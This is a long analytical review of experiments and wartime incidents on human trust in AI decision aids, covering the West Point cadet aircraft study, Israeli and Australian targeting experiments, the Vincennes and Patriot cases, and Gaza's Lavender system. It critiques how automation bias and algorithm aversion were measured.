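Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the original experiment in 2022 and describe it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Polling firms recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China they surveyed only people in cities.

Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out each time whether they were right. Then they identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five of these pictures hid part of the aircraft but showed enough to identify it. The last five were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

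After each answer, an adviser called the aircraft friendly or hostile, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or that it was still being tested and trained. The advice was either right or wrong. These three factors gave eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and couldn't change their answers.

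The experimenters chose the condition at random, so the advice was wrong about half the time, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be, but participants didn't know this. Those who could identify the aircraft from the picture would have done best to ignore the advice, which on average would not have helped even those who couldn't.

The experiment can't show narrowing, because there were only two possible answers and participants had already picked one when the advice appeared. Contrary advice would, if anything, have reminded them of the other answer. The experiment can't show omission errors either, because people who received no advice had no chance to correct themselves.

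### Knowing a little about AI

People changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it must have contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of how accurate those answers were. If people changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in slightly under half of those cases.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to follow its advice most. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with shallow knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Someone who knows nothing about AI may be wary of it, someone who knows a little may trust it without knowing its limits, and an expert should know when to check its advice.

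To test this, they gave each person a score between 0 and 1 for their background in AI. The score combined two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on the quiz.

The table gives the estimated chance that a person would switch after advice from an AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
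|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall fit the prediction, but the fall is less certain than it looks. In the regression behind the last row, a background score of x changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289x − 1.547x²

According to the regression, switching is highest at a background score of 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Horowitz and Kahn put the peak near the average score of 0.22, where it appears in a plot of the raw switching rates. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so in the regression, more background went with more switching for most people.

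The 16% at the far end also seems not to describe any actual participant, since the formula gives that figure for a score of 1 and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the formula gives about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no AI background. So the experiment suggests that people with the most AI background switched less than people in the middle, but gives little reason to think they switched less than complete beginners.

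A bigger problem is that the curve includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. A participant who corrected a mistake after good advice counts the same as one who abandoned a right answer after bad advice. The curve therefore shows how much people relied on the AI, and automation bias is only part of that reliance.

An analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring good judgment. It covers switches that either corrected a mistake or created one. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of these switches were corrections for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. The people with more background seem to have been better at choosing when to take the advice. It isn't obvious why knowing about AI would help someone judge advice about identifying aircraft, and they may simply have looked at the pictures more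 carefully.

People who got every practice aircraft wrong later switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for those who got all five right. The best performers also paid more attention to how the AI was described. They switched about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing, while the worst performers switched about equally often in both cases.

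### Cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets taking West Point's required introductory course in international relations. The researchers reasoned that officers who need to decide quickly might leave more of the decision to software, but that training in military decisions and in AI might make them more careful.

Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked for automation bias using only the easier aircraft, because participants could check the advice on those against the picture.

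| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The two sets of percentages differ because they have different denominators. The AI was right in about half of the 516 trials with cadets, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in those trials. Dividing the 20 errors by the other 258 trials gives 7.8%, and the same calculation for civilians gives 143 / 796, or 18.0%. The regression uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, and background in and attitudes to AI, which changes the figures slightly to 8.3% and 18.2%. These figures are better for judging what happens when an AI makes a mistake.

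Even these figures probably understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI. If people's first answers were right as often as in practice, cadets started with a right answer in about 199 trials and civilians in about 414. Cadets then abandoned it 10% of the time and civilians 35%. This estimate is rough because the timed pictures were harder than the practice ones, but it would widen the gap between the groups.

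The size of the gap is uncertain. The cadets made only 20 of these errors, and each cadet saw wrong AI advice on an easy aircraft about once on average (5 × 2/9 ≈ 1.1). In the regression, a cadet's odds of following the wrong advice were 0.39 times a civilian's. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so the difference could be very large or fairly small.

Cadets also responded more to what they heard about the adviser's testing. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Civilians changed 11.7% and 11.4%. Neither group treated the AI and the human analyst very differently. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice the rates in its text, and it doesn't explain why.)

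Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets used the information they had sensibly, because testing is normally evidence of quality. In this experiment it wasn't, since the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often. An officer can safely rely on such assurances only if the testing behind them is sound.

### Did people reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion than the civilians, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the numbers probably can't support either conclusion.

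The paper describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals of 1,592 trials for civilians and 516 for cadets are close to the expected number of all easy trials with AI advice. Each person identified five easy aircraft and received AI advice on about four-ninths of them, which makes 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 trials for civilians and 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 for cadets. Counting only trials in which the AI and the participant disagreed should give roughly half as many.

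If half of those trials had correct advice, the reported counts mean that cadets "rejected" correct advice 229 times out of 258 and civilians 718 times out of 796, or roughly 90% of the time in both groups. Many of them had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed, since it is hard to believe that people were that stubborn.

With this scoring, someone who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score 0% for automation bias and 50% for algorithm aversion. Both groups' algorithm aversion scores are close to 50%, which may reflect the scoring more than their attitude to algorithms.

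The practice scores again allow a rough correction. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, then in about 199 of the 229 apparent rejections the cadet already agreed with the advice, and cadets refused good advice in about 30 of the 59 cases where they needed it. The same calculation for civilians gives 304 refusals out of 382. The refusal rates would then be about 51% for cadets and 80% for civilians, so cadets would have been much better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. The difference would be smaller if people were less accurate on the timed pictures. The researchers could settle this by counting only the trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

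Even then, a refusal might not show distrust of the AI. The paper acknowledges that a person may keep their answer simply because they are confident in it.

### Does military training explain the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as a success for West Point's teaching. The academy teaches AI to all its cadets, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was the relationship between people and machines on the battlefield. But because every cadet in the experiment had this education, there was no untrained group of cadets for comparison, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove training was the cause.

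The cadets' skill at the task is a serious alternative explanation. The civilians got only 52% right during practice, with a clear picture and unlimited time, while guessing between the two possible answers would get 50%. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has some reason to follow an extensively tested adviser. Doing so would be a mistake, but not quite automation bias, because the person had no better information they knew how to use. The cadets could usually identify the aircraft themselves. They also behaved like the best performers in the 2022 survey, who switched answers less often and paid more attention to how well tested the AI was.

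It is harder to say how much of the gap skill explains. In the 2022 survey, people who identified all five practice aircraft correctly were about 7 percentage points less likely to switch than people who identified none, a difference of 1.4 points per aircraft. Cadets got about 1.25 more right than civilians, which would account for less than 2 points of the 10-point gap. The gap also remains when the regression adjusts for practice accuracy. However, five aircraft are a crude test of skill. Someone guessing would get at least four right almost 19% of the time, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the difference in ability.

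The civilians may also have tried less hard. Someone who clicked at random would start with the right answer half the time and then switch half the time, and so would appear to follow wrong advice in 25% of trials. Careless clicking would therefore produce both the civilians' poor practice scores and their frequent errors. The cadets had more reason to concentrate, because they were doing the survey for a course and might one day need to recognize aircraft.

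The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and by 2025 most students had probably seen a chatbot make something up. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still works because recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on technology and because most people still know little about AI. This addresses concerns about the task, but not about whether trust in the adviser changed. They also accept that some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI comes from the spread of AI tools since 2022.

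Another difference is that the civilians lived in nine countries, and the regression doesn't adjust for country, although the original study did. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took part, perhaps the ones who were keener or more interested in AI. American students at a selective civilian university, tested in the same month, would have been a much closer match.

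### What the cadets knew and thought about AI

Once the regression accounted for being a cadet, AI background had almost no relationship with following wrong advice. If AI education protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI should have made fewer errors within each group too. However, the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the 2022 survey.

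That curve doesn't explain the cadets' results very well either. Kahn and colleagues write that the cadets were nearer its well-calibrated end, with an average background score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. But the regression in the 2022 survey puts the peak in switching at about 0.42, so the cadets should have been among the most willing to switch. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the newer study gave more weight to the quiz and counted science and engineering degrees as experience. Even so, it would be risky to treat the cadets' caution as confirmation of the curve.

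Their attitudes may be more relevant. The researchers subtracted the share of people who disagreed with a statement from the share who agreed. By this measure, civilians leaned towards thinking AI more accurate than people (+26.6 points), while cadets leaned slightly against that view (−6.9). Cadets were more worried about the dangers of AI and more excited about it, but less likely to call it sinister. Defense One mistakenly reports some of these figures as the percentage of cadets who held each view. A difference of 87.7 points, for instance, could mean that 90% agreed and 2.3% disagreed.

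In the aircraft task, people's overall score for attitudes to AI didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice, and cadets scored slightly higher than civilians. The score combines excitement about AI with belief in its accuracy, so it might hide an effect of that belief alone. Doubting an AI's accuracy would plausibly help someone catch its errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment in which people checked an AI's suggestions, sceptics caught more mistakes, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured.

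The best way to test whether training works would be to randomly assign half of a year's cadets to receive it before the experiment and the other half to receive it afterwards. Both halves would then have gone through the same admissions process and be about equally good at identifying aircraft. The AI adviser should also be right more often than wrong, as any system worth using would be, because otherwise participants would do better by ignoring it.

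### Trained doctors and Australian cadets

People trained in AI can still show automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

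For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so the harm in those cases was probably larger.

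The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so we can't tell how much the course helped, if at all. But 20 hours of teaching did not remove the problem, and neither does medical experience. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced ones did hardly better than beginners.

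In an Australian experiment, military trainees seemed to take little notice of AI. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching or walking past a soldier from their own side. The trainees watched through a gunsight and decided whether to shoot. In some films the stranger pulled out a weapon, and in others a phone or a camera. Some films had a label like those from image-recognition software, and the label was sometimes wrong.

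The labels had no significant effect on whether the 54 trainees made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the films were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred the films and tested another 27 people. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no significant difference.

The labels also failed to help when people needed them, so this result is only partly good news about automation bias. In the clear films, the researchers' model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision about a stranger in military clothing if he carried a rifle, but only 32% if he carried an unusually shaped camera. About two-thirds of the trainees would have shot the man with the camera. The model provides no evidence that correct labels prevented this kind of mistake better than incorrect ones, though it estimates one average effect of the labels for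 rifles and cameras together.

There was also too little data to rule out a sizeable effect. In the blurred version of those films, the estimated chance of correctly shooting a uniformed man carrying a rifle was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with no label, but the 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that people ignore the labels when they feel confident in what they see. This fits the skill explanation for the West Point results, since cadets who could recognise the aircraft had little need for the AI's advice. A related article from the Australian Army Research Centre questions researchers' common assumption that people always give an AI's output some weight.

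The two experiments differ in ways that limit the comparison. The Australian labels described what was on the screen and didn't recommend shooting, and the trainees gave no initial answer before seeing them. The trainees had also heard about the limits of AI target recognition in a briefing, which may have made them more cautious.

None of these trainees was an officer approving a real target. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", and his team suggests testing sergeants and mid-career officers next. Israeli researchers have already tested 2,015 military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found more algorithm aversion than automation bias, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

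## Soldiers deciding whether to approve a recommended strike

Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a simulated strike when the target came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from an AI system. The difference was largest when the strike was likely to harm many civilians, and it disappeared when people received more detailed information. In *Black Box Warfare*, Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross (2026) present these results as evidence of algorithm aversion, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. But their experiments compare responses to human and AI recommendations, and people who prefer the human's can still approve too many of the AI's.

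### A replica of a targeting system

The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in real targeting, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 people. Participants judged simulated scenarios in which either AI or human analysts had produced the intelligence on a target. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they ask whether people would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or rely more on human analysts because they doubted the AI or worried about who would answer for its mistakes.

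The second answer fits the results better. Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The abstract and Shereshevsky's article give the direction of the effects but no approval rates, so neither shows how large, and therefore how important, the effects are.

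According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post about the paper, the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data, and men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. None of these traits helps anyone tell whether a target is genuine, so a person can approve a bad strike without trusting the software much.

The West Point cadets, by contrast, treated an AI and a human analyst much the same when they identified aircraft. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. That might explain the difference, because the cadets did not have to weigh civilian deaths.

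### Why expected harm could widen the gap

The gap may widen with expected harm because people feel that a machine shouldn't decide which civilians die, or simply because they think human analysts are somewhat more reliable.

Suppose an officer believes that a human analyst identifies targets correctly 90% of the time and the software 80% of the time. The officer wants to be at least 60% sure before approving a strike in an empty field, and at least 85% sure before approving one that could kill ten civilians. The officer would then approve the strike in the field on either source's recommendation, but the strike near civilians only on the analyst's. The officer trusts the software less than the analyst in both cases, but this affects the decision only when civilians are at risk.

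This counts as algorithm aversion only if the officer is wrong about the software. If the software makes twice as many mistakes as the analyst, turning down its recommendation is sensible. If the two are equally accurate, the officer is rejecting advice for a bad reason.

The comparison between sources can't rule out automation bias either. In another invented case, the evidence justifies 50 of 100 recommended strikes. People approve 80 when an analyst recommends them and 70 when the software does. They trust the software less, yet they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes on its recommendation. To detect automation bias, the researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong and whether participants had enough information to notice.

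### When the explanation supports a mistake

Shereshevsky and colleagues found that explanations reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. The gap in approval between the software's strikes and the analyst's could have narrowed because people approved more of the software's, fewer of the analyst's, or both. Even if they approved more of the software's, the value of the explanations depends on which strikes they approved.

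Suppose the software recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 are wrong. People would approve 75 of the 100 if a human analyst recommended them, but only 60 if the software did. The table shows two kinds of explanation that would each close this gap.

| What people see | Sound strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
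| Explanation that makes every strike more convincing | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Explanation that helps people spot mistakes | 72 | 3 | 75 |

Officers approve three more wrong strikes with the first explanation and nine fewer with the second, but their total approval rate is the same with both. A military that measured success by how often officers accepted the software's advice would rate the two explanations equally.

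CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that language models can also make up explanations, leading users to accept more wrong recommendations. Asking officers whether an explanation helped may not reveal this problem, since doctors' opinions of explanations didn't predict their behaviour in the sepsis dosing experiment.

Source data should be more useful to an officer than a score such as "92% confident" because the officer can check the data. If the software identifies a man as a fighter because his phone was at a weapons store three times, an officer who knows that the man recently sold the phone can reject the target.

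But three pieces of data may be a poor sample of what the software has. If the phone was also at the bakery next door every morning, and the display leaves this out, the three visits to the weapons store will look more suspicious than they are. Clive Robinson, another commenter on Schneier's post, similarly objects that someone who can see the inputs still can't tell whether the system has left others out. An explanation that included the strongest evidence against striking each target would make such mistakes easier to catch.

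### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

The Australian experiment with trainee officers could test for automation bias because it included wrong AI outputs and the correct answers were known. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked each trainee to act as a gunner 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 films of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger took out a weapon, a phone or a camera.

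The AI labels' effect wasn't statistically significant, and it was small in the clear films, where trainees decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect ones. In the blurred films, they did best with incorrect labels, at 72.2%, compared with 69.4% with correct labels and 66.7% with none.

These trainees had good reason to ignore the AI, because the experiment made its labels about whether someone had a weapon correct only about half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the briefing's warning about AI errors also led some trainees to ignore the labels. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the AI correct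 80% of the time in future experiments, which would give people a reason to use it and make them more likely to trust it too much.

The trainees' accounts suggest they paid some attention to the labels. In the blurred films, they said correct labels had helped in 37.7% of cases and incorrect ones had hurt in 45.2%. But they also said incorrect labels had helped in 22.1% of cases. The researchers think this happened when a wrong label agreed with a trainee's own mistake. Trainees were usually confident even when they were wrong, and more confident in the blurred films than in the clear ones.

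The researchers also conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot, but their figures seem to show the opposite. They report 96.1% correct decisions for holding fire in the clear films and 68.9% for shooting, and take the lower figure to mean that trainees often failed to shoot when they should have. However, the chart behind these figures groups the results by what the trainees decided, which would mean that 31.1% of the shots were at people without weapons, while only 3.9% of the decisions to hold fire spared someone who was armed.

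Combined with the overall accuracy of 77.6%, these percentages imply that trainees shot about four in ten of the unarmed strangers in the clear films and about half in the blurred films. This fits the researchers' statistical model, in which most trainees shot the man with the unusual camera. So although the trainees ignored the AI, they still made many fatal mistakes by relying on what they saw.

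### What senior US officers say they would trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust military AI. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions that differ in several features at once. A computer varies the features at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the ratings.

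Each officer rated nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people had over it, and how many civilians died. Officers gave ratings from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

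| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

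The effect of civilian deaths equals about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. One officer wrote of accepting civilian casualties if the technology "saves at least as many US soldiers". Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did which other countries had adopted it. Full autonomy reduced trust more when the technology carried out strikes.

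The officers, like the Israeli participants, were less favourable to AI when more civilian deaths were involved. But every description in Lushenko's survey involved AI, so the result doesn't show that the officers held AI to a stricter standard than they would hold people. They might have given an equally low rating to a human-planned operation that killed as many civilians. The officers surveyed also knew how many people had died, whereas an officer approving a strike has only an estimate.

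Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers have reservations, but the survey recorded no decisions, and an officer with reservations may still approve a recommended strike when forty more recommendations are waiting. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

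The officers preferred shared control to full autonomy, giving them average trust scores of 0.68 and 0.59, and one wrote that AI should never have the final say. But if officers trust a system because a person checks it, they need evidence that the person catches its mistakes.

### More targets and less time

The pace of war could change how carefully people check recommendations. Some Australian trainees complained that 20 seconds felt too long and that nothing seemed urgent. In the pathology and chatbot experiments, deadlines didn't clearly make people follow wrong advice more often, so those results don't justify assuming that hurried soldiers will approve everything. But a survey without deadlines can't rule that out. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) treat speed as a danger to human oversight, alongside cognitive bias and system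 errors.

Soldiers may also behave differently when researchers are studying their decisions. They might want to look independent, like the people in Almog's image task, and so accept the AI's targets less readily than they would on an ordinary shift.

Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about automation bias. In an illustration, a traditional human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day. One officer reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, even without breaks. Reports about Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems have raised similar concerns about scale.

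At 50 a day, the system would produce 18,250 targets in a year. Suppose officers approve 90% of the 100 targets that people find in a year, but only 60% of those from the software. This would be strong evidence that officers prefer targets found by people, but strikes would still rise from 90 a year to 10,950 if the military could carry them all out. A lower approval rate therefore does little to limit strikes if the number of recommendations grows much faster than the rate falls.

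Shereshevsky would see a danger even if every target were lawful. The law of war doesn't require armies to attack every lawful target, and they have often held back, sometimes because they couldn't find or strike everything. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor, argue that software weakens this practical limit. They suggest presuming a software-assisted strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule could backfire by encouraging the defending side to hide its forces among civilians.

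The argument about scale is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says. An army determined to destroy as much as possible might do so without the software, and nobody has measured how much difference the software makes.

### Choices other than yes or no

An officer who doesn't want to approve a strike now may not want to cancel it either. Suppose the software recommends bombing a commander's house at nine in the evening, with six civilians probably inside. The officer could wait until the commander leaves, send a drone to check who is there, use a smaller weapon, or cancel the strike. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* explains that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires precautions to verify that a target is a military objective. Gathering more intelligence may therefore be a legal duty as well as an option.

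An experiment that records only approval or rejection does not distinguish an officer who wants to wait until morning from one who thinks the software has identified the wrong man. It also does not show how many options an officer compared before approving the strike.

This could change how the Israeli result should be interpreted. Some participants may have rejected strikes recommended by the software because they felt more need for confirmation than when a human officer vouched for the target. That would be closer to careful verification than to aversion. The extra information might then have closed the gap by answering their questions, or by making the case look complete enough that they stopped asking.

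The yes-or-no question may narrow the options, because it presents one target and one action, and the officer has to think of any others. The airline pilots who received a finished route for the Portland flight had tools for drawing alternatives, but none worked out routes on both sides of the storm. An officer who can only press yes or no has even less encouragement to look for alternatives.

The Australian trainees did have a third option, which was to keep watching before they fired. Since the stranger's weapon, phone or camera appeared only near the end, waiting was often the best way to avoid a mistake. The researchers recorded what was in the gunsight at each shot, but their main analysis counts only whether the final decision was correct. The timing of the shots could show whether a label such as "rifle" made trainees stop watching sooner.

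Researchers could run a fuller test with the replica targeting system. They could add buttons for waiting, requesting particular intelligence and changing the weapon, and record which information each person opened. Some recommendations would be wrong, and people could find contradictory evidence if they looked for it. If people approved fewer strikes when the software recommended them but also considered fewer alternatives, researchers would detect a narrowing that they would miss by measuring only the approval rate.

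## Wartime incidents from 1988 to 2026

Unlike the trainees and survey participants, soldiers in real incidents have faced people shooting at them, orders to hurry, and responsibility for the deaths that followed. But nobody can rerun an incident without the software, and armies keep most of the records secret, so these cases can show how a wrong decision came about but rarely how much the software contributed to it.

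### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the Airbus was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation and could compare the crew's reports with tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system.

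| Shortly before the launch | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder | A code of the kind airliners send | A code the crew linked to Iranian F-14s |

Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. People therefore cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, for example, write that the crew rejected the system's correct identification of a civilian aircraft.

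However, Aegis supplied only the plane's height, speed and transponder code, and people had to work out whether it was an airliner. Military aircraft can send the same type of code as airliners, so even a correct reading didn't prove that the plane was civilian. The track carried the label "unknown, assumed enemy", which was standard for unidentified aircraft in that area.

The belief that Flight 655 was an F-14 also started with a machine reading, a military code that one operator saw on a separate console. According to Fogarty, the operator had aimed the equipment at Bandar Abbas airport when the plane took off and hadn't moved it to follow the plane, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. This is an inference, because the tapes contain no such code from Flight 655.

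After that, crew members reported a descent that wasn't happening. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning they unconsciously made the evidence fit what they expected. The displays made this mistake easier because the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. Someone had to read it as a number on a small display and compare several readings to tell whether the plane was climbing.

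The captain considered other possibilities. An officer warned him that the aircraft might be commercial, the ship broadcast several warnings, and he let the aircraft come much closer than the distance at which he had first said he would shoot. But he had less than four minutes to decide, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time.

The Vincennes incident was mainly a case of people confirming an existing belief under pressure. The investigation doesn't support calling it "algorithm aversion", which would mean that the crew knew what the system had concluded and chose to disregard it. The published version of the official account also left out that the ship was in Iranian waters, which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the incident, acknowledged in 1992.

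### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them on their screen. They checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because of a power fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

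The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria for this type of missile were too general. They covered weapons from around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The battery also had no working data link to its headquarters, so the crew couldn't easily see what others knew about the track.

This was a commission error, but it is less clear that it was automation bias, because the crew had hardly any better information to use. They could have waited, and the inquiry found that the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But to a crew who believed a missile was about to hit them, waiting must have looked like the most dangerous choice.

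The Patriot operators' training made them less likely to wait before firing, because it had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system.

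The board also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been false. Operators can't learn to expect so many false alarms from exercises in which every alarm is real.

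The F/A-18 case involved a different mistake. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that Patriot operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, and a battery in automatic mode fired without an order to shoot. The people involved thought they could still choose whether to fire, but they had already made that decision by readying the launchers in automatic mode.

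### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli army has used several data systems to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender deals with people. Most of what is publicly known about how officers used them comes from investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published by *+972 Magazine* and its partner Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024.

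The Lavender article relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point flagged as many as 37,000 people. An internal check of several hundred names had found about 10% were wrong. Some officers, whom the article describes as a "rubber stamp", said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

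Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one officer. If 10% were wrong, the list would include 3,700 people who weren't militants. Checking that a target is male would catch some mistakes, but not the mistake of listing a male rescue worker because his phone records resembled a fighter's.

The army disputes the central claims. In a statement that *The Guardian* published in April 2024, it said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify every target. The accounts may partly describe different things, because officers can skip verification that an army requires.

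Later reporting hasn't confirmed the 20-second figure or cleared the army. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that officers had argued internally about the quality of intelligence produced with AI and whether it was getting enough scrutiny. The same month, *The New York Times* described an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Commanders gave that permission, and it would have raised the death toll whatever software the army used.

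The 20 seconds also covers only one step. *+972* reports that other people or systems then had to locate the person, estimate how many civilians were nearby and choose a bomb. A longer check could have happened at one of those steps, but the officers' descriptions give little reason to think it usually did.

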